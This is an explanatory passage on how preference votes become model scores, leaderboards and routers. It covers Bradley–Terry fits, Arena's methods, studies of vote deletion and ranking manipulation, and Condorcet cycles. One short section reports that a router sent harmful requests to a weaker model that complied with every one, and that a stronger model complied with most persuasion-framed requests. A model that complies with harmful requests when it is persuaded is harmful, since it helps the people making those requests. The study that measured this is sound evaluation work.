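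Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with artificial items whose true utilities they knew. They measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned utility gaps, ignoring which item was ahead, so that putting items in the right order was not enough to score well. The correlation was clearly above zero for Bradley–Terry models in every setting, including one where the simulated annotators never made mistakes. In that setting, the network could not use the frequency of mistakes to estimate the gaps, so it must have learned about them from how the items' features related to the choices. Adding simulated response times, which are shorter when a preference is stronger, raised the correlation further, so the choices alone had not revealed everything about the gaps.

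This is good evidence that a fitted score contains more than an ordering. But Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing utilities between the two. The data don't determine the constant added to all utilities for each kind of prompt, though this doesn't affect the choice between models. The choice does depend on the unit in which utility is measured, and votes on poems and code share a unit only if annotators are equally reliable at judging both. Whitfill and Slocum also found that Bradley–Terry scores were poor predictors of what annotators said they would pay for an improvement.

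### Comparing whole models directly

A developer who knew which of two models they preferred overall would not need a common unit, or any utilities, but finding out is difficult. Whitfill and Slocum guess that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. Even then, the annotator could easily miss a rare but serious fault. If a model makes a dangerous error on one prompt in 10,000, someone who tries 500 prompts has only about a 5% chance of seeing it.

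The answer also contains little information, since it ranks two finished models without showing which responses decided the ranking. That may be enough for picking a release from ten candidates, which takes nine comparisons if preferences are transitive. Comparing whole models is far too slow for training, where each of thousands of small updates amounts to a choice between the model before and after it.

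People can compare models much faster if the models differ on only a few prompts. Two prompts are enough to find how much one improvement is worth relative to another. Suppose one model improves the spelling on the second prompt but always makes the medical error, while the other leaves the spelling alone and avoids the medical error with probability p. With the utilities in the example, the developer is indifferent when 100p = 0.2, so p is 0.002, or 1 in 500. Always avoiding the error is therefore worth 500 times as much as always improving the spelling.

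People answering these questions only say which of two models is better, so each answer is still ordinal. The answers reveal the exchange rate because the models differ on two prompts at once. If the rate could be anywhere between 1/1,000 and 1,000, five well-chosen questions narrow it down to within a factor of two. For 1,000 prompts, this takes about 5,000 questions, assuming people can think clearly about probabilities as small as one in 500.

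Another way to avoid numbers is to ask people which of two improvements is larger. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, who showed that, under suitable assumptions, a ranking of differences in utility determines the utilities themselves, except for the choice of zero point and unit. This would give exchange rates between prompts only if people compared an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another.

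### The weights inside a win rate

Since direct comparison is so expensive, evaluators usually average the results from single prompts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defines a preference between policies in this way. We draw a prompt at random, take a response from each policy, and ask how likely a random person is to prefer the first policy's response. If the average over prompts is above one half, the first policy is preferable. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate is

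W(π) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) w(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of test prompts that are x, and w(x, y) is the chance that someone prefers y to the opponent's response.

This is Whitfill and Slocum's utility function for models, with r(x, y) = p(x) w(x, y). So ranking models by their win rate against a fixed opponent is consistent, and it implies an exchange rate between prompts. But that rate depends on how often the evaluator included each prompt and how many people prefer each response, not on how much anyone cares about the difference. Since w is never more than 1, whether an improvement prevents a poisoning or corrects a comma, it can be worth at most p(x).

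In the three-prompt example, each prompt has a weight of one third, and model A wins 33% of the comparisons. If the evaluator replaces the medical question with three versions of it, and A avoids the error in all of them, A wins three of the five comparisons, or 60%.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the win rate is the only evaluation that the data themselves support. They require an evaluation to meet two conditions. With one prompt and one response from each model, it must increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response to its opponent's. With several prompts or responses, it must average over them in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that any evaluation meeting both conditions is an average of h(P), where P is the probability that people prefer the model's response and h is some increasing function.

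Models A and B can be compared by averaging h(P) over prompts, where P is the proportion of people who prefer A's response and h is a chosen function. If h leaves P unchanged, the result is A's ordinary win rate. If h converts P to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the result is the average reward that RLHF maximises, apart from a constant and the KL penalty. These two choices of h can select different models, and the comparisons don't determine which to use. Suppose 99% of people prefer A's response on one prompt, but only 25% prefer it on each of two others. A's win rate is 49.7%, so B wins narrowly. But A's log-odds are 4.6, −1.1 and −1.1, which average 0.8, so A wins clearly on that measure.

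No choice of h solves the problem of the medical error and the spelling mistake, because h gives the same value to any two improvements that win the same share of votes. Zhang and Ranganath's second condition also requires each prompt to count in proportion to its frequency, so a prompt's importance cannot affect its weight. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's. If preference data support only some form of win rate, a developer who wants to give important prompts more weight needs information beyond those data.

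Developers can also change how much one improvement counts relative to another by transforming the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends centring the rewards and then taking ln σ(r), which keeps responses in the same order but puts more emphasis on improving poor ones. Raising a centred reward from −1 to 0 gains 0.62 after the transformation, while raising it from 3 to 4 gains only 0.03, so two improvements that were equal before now differ by a factor of about 20. Developers may have good reasons to concentrate on poor responses, but they can't tell from a ranking of responses whether 20 is the right factor.

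Even when average utility is the right goal and the scores are accurate, the model with the highest average utility may not have the highest win rate. Suppose A leads B by 4 on one prompt and trails by 1 on each of four others. The two models have the same average utility, but under the Bradley–Terry formula A wins only 41% of the votes, because once A wins nearly every vote on a prompt, a larger lead there adds little. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs a test case from real Arena votes by dividing the prompts into 30 groups and fitting separate scores for 52 models in each group. It then changes the weights of the groups by up to a factor of five while keeping the average utilities of five selected models the same. The win rates between those five models can still change.

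An evaluator can instead choose the weights openly. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models the overall win rate as a weighted sum of win rates in separate categories. Suppose a model wins 90% of medical comparisons and 20% in each of two writing categories. Its overall win rate is 43% with equal weights, but 76% if medicine has a weight of 0.8 and each writing category has a weight of 0.1. The evaluator has to justify these weights with something other than the votes. Within medicine, preventing a fatal overdose still counts no more than correcting a brand name if both improvements win the same share of votes.

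## How do leaderboards and routers choose models from votes?

A leaderboard combines many people's votes into one ranking of models, which helps someone who wants a single model for everything. A router chooses a model for each prompt. Arena runs well-known examples of both. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. By February 2026, it had collected more than 5 million votes.

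### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a prompt and gets responses from two models without seeing their names. The visitor picks the better response, or votes that the two are tied or both bad, and then learns which models wrote them.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least one model in each pair to be publicly available already. At least 20% of comparisons involve only public models. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, though Arena may show new and leading ones more often.

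Arena then discards some votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that removes most copies of very common prompts, eliminating about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which users try to identify the model, and affects less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

The remaining votes go into a weighted Bradley–Terry fit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a decisive vote counts as two wins for the preferred model and a tie counts as one win for each. Since July 2025, Arena has also given each vote less weight the more votes its pair of models has. If one pair has ten times as many votes as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much.

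Arena states that this weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it samples the pairs. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, extra votes on one pair shift the scores, and the weights do cancel that shift. But the scores still depend on which models are compared and on the choice to count every pair equally.

To get the published score, Arena multiplies the fitted value by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. A lead of 400 points then means odds of 10 to 1, and for a lead of D points

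P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Lead in points | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

These win rates count a tie as half a win. A model 25 points ahead might win 40% of its comparisons with the other model, tie 27% and lose 33%.

### Confidence intervals and rank spreads

Arena lists a model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. With 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the 95% confidence interval is about 22 points either way, even if the opponents' scores are known exactly. With 10,000 votes, it is about 7 points either way. Arena used to estimate these intervals by refitting the scores to many random resamples of the votes. In July 2025, it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals much faster. The new weights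 made the intervals wider, so more models now tie. Since July 2026, Arena has also published AutoEval scores, which are automatic ratings for models still waiting for votes.

In November 2025, Arena began showing both a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position the model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals. The best position is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's interval.

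Suppose models A, B and C have scores of 1500, 1492 and 1484, each plus or minus 5 points. A's interval overlaps B's, and B's overlaps C's, so the rank spreads are 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C. Arena treats models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, so A and C are tied because both could be second. But A's lowest plausible score, 1495, is above C's highest, 1489, so comparing their intervals directly is a better way to choose between them.

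A statistically clear lead can also be small. With enough votes, Arena could firmly establish that one model is 5 points ahead of another, but voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model's response almost half the time, so a slightly lower price could easily matter more than the difference in score.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so they used calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes that contributed most and refitted the scores to check that the order changed. Because of this check, every reversal they report is real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also work.

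Deleting just two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes moved the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In both deleted votes, the second-placed model had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these have the most influence because the fit chooses scores that make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A model that loses a match it had a 90% chance of winning falls 0.9 wins short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. Deleting the upset therefore raises the model's score more than deleting the even-match loss would.

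Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding and reversing votes. They also measured effects on the whole ranking and on the confidence intervals. The table combines the two sets of results for first place.

| Data | Comparisons | Deletions that changed first place (Huang and colleagues) | Reversals that changed first place (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
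|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Arena, questions about images | about 29,800 | 28 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, judged by people | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Professional basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions on the text data where Huang and colleagues needed two, so we should not assume that either search found the minimum.

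MT-Bench, which compares only six models, had the most robust ranking. Huang and colleagues think this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. The basketball result suggests that the gap between contestants also matters, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal contestants whatever the quality of the data. Basketball scores aren't subjective judgments, but deleting 17 of more than 100,000 games still changed the top team.

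The figure of 0.003% reflects a near tie for first place between two similar models, and doesn't mean that the rest of the leaderboard is arbitrary. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 votes in the text data, chosen to disrupt the overall order as much as possible, less than 1% of model pairs changed places. Changing 30 random votes had almost no effect.

Confidence intervals give some protection. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried to push one model so far past its neighbour that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped, which took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the scores alone. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on the text data, for example, it took 19 deletions instead of two.

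They also removed whole models along with all their votes. Removing the most influential model from the text data eliminated 6.2% of the votes, moved 28 other models by up to 10 places and changed five places in the top ten. If votes fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, removing an AI model would only make the other scores less precise. The experiment is harsher than Arena's own practice, which keeps a retired model's votes in the calculation because they still contain information about its opponents.

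Someone who wants to manipulate the ranking can use the same calculations. In simulations, Oyarhoseini and colleagues moved chosen models across a boundary in the ranking with about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for an earlier vote-rigging method.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also influence the ranking without manipulating votes, by choosing which version of a model to enter. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

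Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions before releasing Llama 4. They argued that private testing let a few large companies try many versions and publish only the best result, and that the same companies also received much more of Arena's data. Arena replied that any developer could test models before release, that its policy on this was public, and that it published a score only for the model a developer released, not the highest score from testing.

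Both sides are partly right, because picking the best of several versions can raise a score in two ways, one of which is luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest will be about 17 points too high on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 22 points too high. New votes on the chosen version remove this error. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its public release.

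Testing several versions can also raise a developer's score for a real reason. If voters like some versions more than others, the developer will release one they like more, and new votes will confirm its score. Whether that version is also more useful depends on how well a quick vote measures usefulness. Arena still lets developers test several versions, and it shares conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. These conversations show developers examples of what Arena's users ask for and prefer.

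Arena's current rules address the Maverick problem more directly. If a developer puts a model on Arena before its public release and wants a score at launch, it must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Adjusting for style

Maverick's experimental version wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. Arena's style control is meant to reduce the advantage of this kind of writing. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

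log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ might be the difference in length between the two responses and z₂ the difference in the number of headings. If longer responses win more often whichever model wrote them, the fitted γ₁ is positive, and the scores s no longer include that advantage.

Arena uses the same method to correct clear errors. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier responses. Arena added a term for each bias.

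A response shouldn't win because it is on the left, but whether length should count is less clear. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on reports that AI models had written about users' own data. Reports with more figures and tables won more often, and so did those that took longer to produce, even after allowing for which models wrote them. Voters most often said they preferred the winning report because it was more complete.

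Complete reports are usually longer, and the regression can't separate useful detail from padding, so adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for completeness. An adjusted score estimates which model would win if both responses had the same length and formatting, which can differ from the model people prefer. The effect of style on votes also varies by task, which is why Arena went back to unadjusted scores as the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025.

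### Adding factual accuracy

Arena argues that style matters in conversation and that the bigger concern is errors hidden by style. In July 2026, it introduced an optional ranking that measures those errors directly.

Arena picks a random sample of comparisons and extracts the claims from both responses. It keeps those that someone could check on the web, such as the age of a president, and drops opinions, such as whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrected these estimates using a set of claims that had already been checked. At launch, it had labelled more than 2 million claims, and 87% of those from ordinary chats and 89% of those from searches were true.

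The response with the higher average probability wins the comparison on facts, and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win. When only one response contains checkable claims, it ties if they are true on the whole and loses if they are false. A response that makes no checkable claims therefore never loses on facts.

Arena then looks for one set of scores that fits both kinds of result. In simplified form, the fit minimises

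(1 − w) × loss on people's votes + w × loss on factual results

Both losses are ordinary Bradley–Terry losses, and w is the weight on facts. By default, w is 25%.

Suppose there are only two models, A and B. People prefer A 60% of the time, but the factual results favour B by 70 to 30. If the factual results have weight w, the best fit gives A a win rate of 0.6(1 − w) + 0.3w. At the default weight of 25%, A's win rate is 52.5% and it ranks first. At a weight of one third the models tie, and at 50% A's win rate is 45%, so B ranks first.

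The order of the two models therefore depends on w, and neither the votes nor the checked claims determine what w should be. Arena's designers chose 25%, and they say that at this weight, inaccurate models and accurate but unhelpful ones both have essentially no chance of topping the leaderboard. That aim is sensible, but someone looking up drug doses would want a different weight from someone writing short stories. Arena lets users see how each model's score changes with w. As the weight on facts rises, GPT and Grok models mostly gain or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models mostly stay level or lose.

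The factual result involves another value judgement, because averaging over claims weights them equally. If two responses contain the same number of claims, a wrong dose in one lowers its average as much as a wrong film release date in the other.

### Agent Arena doesn't rank by pairwise votes

Arena did not use pairwise votes for the AI agent leaderboard it launched in June 2026. An agent may work for many steps, running commands and writing files, and a person would need a long time to compare two sessions. Agent Arena instead assigns each session a random model and records signals about what happens. According to Arena, a model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average across all models. Because assignment is random, no model systematically gets the harder tasks.

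The first version used five signals: whether users marked a task as a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, whether the agent fixed mistakes when corrected, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist. Arena recorded about 160,000 tasks in one week.

These signals contain cardinal information, but a signal can still measure the wrong thing. The signal for fixing mistakes originally counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent, so an agent that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed this in September 2026. In October it changed the signal for failed commands, which had also left out agents that made no errors, and many models moved on the leaderboard.

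The overall score was originally the plain average of the five signals, so a rise of one percentage point in confirmed successes counted as much as a fall of one point in imaginary tools. Designers had to choose this equal weighting, as with the factuality weight. On 18 November 2026, Arena replaced the overall ranking with a new Agent Arena Index and updated the definitions of its signals.

### Choosing between a strong and a weak model

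A leaderboard recommends the same model for every prompt, even though models have different strengths and prices. Routers try to improve on this by using the prompt to choose a model before any model has answered. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) describes early routers trained on Arena votes. Each chose between GPT-4, at about $24.70 per million tokens (pieces of text), and the much weaker Mixtral 8x7B, at about $0.24.

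The router estimates the probability that the strong model's response would beat the weak model's. If the estimate is at least some threshold α, the router sends the prompt to the strong model. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to the weak one. Raising α saves money and lowers quality.

The training data contained 65,000 comparisons between 64 models, so any particular pair had few comparisons. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by Arena score. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and combined the votes from comparisons between strong and weak models.

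RouteLLM measured how often a router had to use GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between GPT-4 and a weaker model. On MT-Bench, choosing at random required GPT-4 for 49% of prompts, while the best router trained on Arena votes needed it for 25%. Adding about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 to the training data lowered the best router's share to 13%, which cut the cost by a factor of 3.66 compared with choosing at random.

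Routers trained on Arena votes alone did no better than chance on other kinds of question. The best router still needed GPT-4 for 45% of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and 54% of school maths problems. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers to the training data reduced the MMLU figure to 35%. The original routers had learned only from the kinds of prompt people type into Arena, which differ from the benchmark questions.

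With this threshold, the router also treats the chance of winning as if it measured the benefit of using the strong model. Suppose the threshold α is 0.6. The strong model has a 90% chance of winning on a request to fix punctuation, where voters can easily see the difference, but a 55% chance on a question about drug interactions, where they can't. The router then sends the punctuation request to the more expensive strong model and the drug question to the weak one.

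### A leaderboard for every prompt

RouteLLM chose between two models. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to rank more than a hundred for any given prompt. Collecting enough votes to rank them separately on each topic would be impractical. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts ask for SQL, a language for querying databases, so a stable ranking for SQL alone would take around a million votes across all topics.

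Prompt-to-Leaderboard trains a language model to read a prompt and return a Bradley–Terry score θ for each of 130 models. For prompt z, the predicted chance that model B beats model A is σ(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z)). An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which θ is the same for every prompt. Like a reward model, the network learns from individual votes, up to 1.5 million of them, by pooling those on similar prompts, but it takes only the prompt as input, whereas a reward model also takes a response.

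One version also learns from votes that both responses were bad. It adds an imaginary bad model with strength 1 on every prompt, and sets the probability of such a vote to 1/(1 + w_A + w_B), where w_A and w_B are the strengths of the two real models. It therefore predicts that voters will reject both responses 14% of the time if both models have strength 3, and 63% of the time if both have strength 0.3. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores would treat these cases alike, because the two models are equally strong in each.

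To route under a cost limit, Frick and colleagues calculate each model's predicted win rate against a typical mix of opponents. They then choose the probability π_m of using each model m so as to

maximise Σ π_m × (win rate of m)

subject to Σ π_m × (cost of m) ≤ C

with probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose three models win 45%, 55% and 60% of the time and cost 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 cents per prompt. With a budget of 0.9 cents, the best solution uses the second and third models half the time each and wins 57.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Frick and colleagues prove that this solution also gives the router the highest possible leaderboard score. The proof fails if people's preferences between models form a cycle.

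Solving the problem separately for each prompt gives every prompt the same budget, even if the expensive model helps much more on some prompts than on others. Suppose it adds 2 percentage points to the win rate on an easy prompt and 30 on a hard one, and the budget pays for it half the time. The router uses it half the time on each prompt and gains 8 points on average. Using it only on the hard prompt costs the same and gains 15. But to move money between prompts, the router has to compare gains on different prompts, and the same gain in win rate may not be worth as much on one as on the other.

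Frick and colleagues tested their routers on Arena in January 2025, without a cost limit, and collected 8,616 votes. The best router scored 1389 and the best single model it could use scored 1364, so the router would be expected to win about 54% of comparisons between them. The router's lead was 51 points in each model's weakest category of prompts, which suggests that routing helped most by avoiding individual models' weaknesses.

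The best router was built on a network with only 1.5 billion parameters and beat larger ones, which Frick and colleagues attribute to chance. But routers of every size they tested scored higher than the best single model. On LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers, the largest router also outscored every model it could choose from, so the benefit wasn't limited to Arena voters' preferences.

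### Arena's Max router

In February 2026, Arena released Max, a router that draws on Arena's millions of votes. The basic version ranked first overall with a score of 1500. A second version, which also takes speed into account, scored 1495 and started responding more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Voters would prefer the faster version's response over the basic version's 49.3% of the time, so nearly all users would lose little by choosing the faster one.

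Max later expanded to images, search and web development. In May 2026, Arena reported that Max beat every model it could choose from in every category it covered except two kinds of image editing, where it came second. In October, Arena released a version for agents, which it says matched top models' performance at 37% lower cost.

As with Arena's image models, these scores come from the same platform that supplied the training votes. On standard benchmarks with fixed questions, Arena reports only that Max did about as well as the top models. Max is still useful if it is faster or cheaper, but its advantage over a single good model is less clear on these benchmarks than on the leaderboard.

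### Do routers recognise an easy prompt?

Routing saves money only if the router can identify the prompts a cheap model can handle. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested this with simple tasks, which it defines as those the weak model answers as well as the strong one. It used three of the RouteLLM routers to choose between GPT-4o and much smaller models.

The routers sent almost all of the simple maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o. One of them sent it every basic arithmetic problem and 99.8% of the easy programming exercises. The routers had apparently learned that strong models tend to win on code and maths, and applied this to every prompt in those categories. Two commercial routers from Amazon, which chose between different pairs of models, did better, sending only 7% and 24% of the easy programming exercises to the stronger model.

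A router can also send a prompt to a model that is too weak to handle it safely. When Kassem and colleagues gave the routers harmful requests, the router that had sent all the arithmetic to GPT-4o sent it only 4% of the harmful requests. The rest went to Mistral 7B, which complied with every harmful request in their tests. GPT-4o refused all the plainly written requests but complied with 60% of those that used elaborate persuasion.

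## Can a score represent preferences that form a cycle?

The proof that Prompt-to-Leaderboard's router gets the highest possible score fails if people's preferences between models form a cycle. Preferences between responses can also form a cycle, even in a group whose members are each consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three explanations of how vaccines work: a short one (A), a detailed one (B) and one told as a story (C).

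| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

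As with one person's cyclic preferences, no scores can match all three majority preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit returns

A Bradley–Terry fit still produces scores for these votes. If annotators cast 99 votes on each pair and each majority is two to one, every response wins 66 + 33 = 99 of its 198 comparisons. The fit therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, and training a policy on equal scores doesn't change it. The scores would be the same if annotators had voted by tossing a coin, or if each majority in the cycle were 99%.

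The tie depends on each pair receiving the same number of votes. If the developer collects three times as many votes on A against B as on each of the other pairs, A scores 0.39 higher than B, with C halfway between them. The ranking is then A, C, B, although two thirds of annotators prefer C to A and two thirds prefer B to C. If the extra votes were on B against C instead, B would rank first.

Votes can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model without containing a cycle. Xing shows that an exact fit exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the earlier example, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 60%. The log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1.10 + 1.10 − 0.41 = 1.79, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly. But scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C agree with the majority on every pair. So evidence against the Bradley–Terry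 model is much easier to find than evidence of a cycle.

### When a cycle is likely

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Agreement here only requires the reward to be higher for whichever response the majority prefers.

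We have already seen that a cycle rules out a reward. Now suppose there is no cycle. Then some response must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start at any response, move to one that beats it, and keep going. With finitely many responses, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, completing a cycle. So we can give the unbeaten response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

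To find out whether preferences contain a cycle, we only need to check groups of three models. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is when several annotators each rank n responses from best to worst, independently and without ties. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In a more general version, which they call the Luce model, each response has a weight. An annotator draws a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows. In both versions, with at least three annotators, the chance of at least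 one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one very quickly.

If three annotators rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings (one in 18) produce a cycle in the majority preference. If they rank 300 responses at random, the responses can be divided into 100 separate trios, and the chance that none of these forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. A cycle is even more likely than this suggests, because the 300 responses also contain trios that overlap.

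These assumptions describe most annotation poorly. If all rankings were equally likely, annotators would rank Lyon above Paris half the time when asked for the capital of France. The Luce model can give better responses larger weights, but the weights have fixed limits, so a long list of responses must contain many that are nearly tied.

The Luce model also implies that a random annotator ranks response i above response j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a large enough population, the majority therefore prefers the response with the larger weight, so there is no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, adding annotators makes cycles rarer. The theorem shows that a small panel's majority preferences will almost certainly contain a cycle if the list of responses is long,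 but it doesn't show that the whole population's preferences are cyclic. A cycle in the whole population would require organised disagreement, such as three equally large groups with the rankings in the table.

In another respect the assumptions are too favourable, because they give every annotator a consistent ranking.

Even when some responses form a cycle, there can also be an overall winner, a response that beats every other. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first three form a cycle, but the fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. They prove that the chance of having an overall winner also approaches zero as responses are added, but much more slowly. With three annotators and n responses, the chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make an overall winner about ten times less likely.

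### Cycles in human votes

Most evidence from people concerns whole models, because a single response rarely gets enough votes to establish a majority. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) examined 33,000 early Arena conversations involving 20 models and found a cycle among three weak models: gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also lists these three as violating transitivity in Arena votes, but one model outside the cycle beat all the others, so someone looking for the best model could ignore the cycle.

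Xing found a cyclic component in the log-odds of Arena votes that was too large to be sampling noise. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that could explain some of it. In 1.8 million Arena votes, comparisons between closely related models were more one-sided than their scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. The likely reason is that related models share most of their quirks, so their errors are correlated, as with the two copies of an essay that differ by one misspelled word.

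Bakshi and colleagues account for this misfit by multiplying the score gap between two versions of the same model by about 1.37. Multiplying by a positive number changes the size of the predicted majority but not which version wins, so the misfit creates no cycles. Correcting it barely changed the leaderboard order. Statistical models designed to represent cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than score-based models.

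### How much is noise?

Too few votes can also produce cycles by chance. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked eight language models by their results in the party game Werewolf. It found no cycles in the full data, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average.

Individual judges make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a judge has a consistent order in mind but picks the wrong response in a share e of comparisons, independently each time. Three choices form a cycle if only the comparison between the top and bottom responses goes wrong, or if only the other two do. The chance of this is

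e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If noise flips each of a judge's answers independently with probability e, a judge who sees the same pair twice gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). This is exactly twice the probability that noise alone makes a trio cyclic. So if a judge changes 8% of its answers on repetition, noise alone should make about 4% of trios cyclic.

People change their answers much more often than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If every change was a reversal, noise could produce cycles in up to about 13% of trios at the first rate and 21% at the second. The true figures are probably lower, because some people may have switched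 to "about the same", and the top and bottom responses in a trio are usually easier to tell apart.

AI judges are easier to test for cycles because they can compare every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied judgments of answers to general instructions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) studied judgments of document summaries. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of trios.

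| Source | Judge | Trios that violated transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| Gupta and Kumar, on coherence | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | 0.8–4.1% |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable, and all these judges are now old. Even a low rate of cycles affects many prompts. Gupta and Kumar compared eight summaries of each document, which makes 56 trios per document. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

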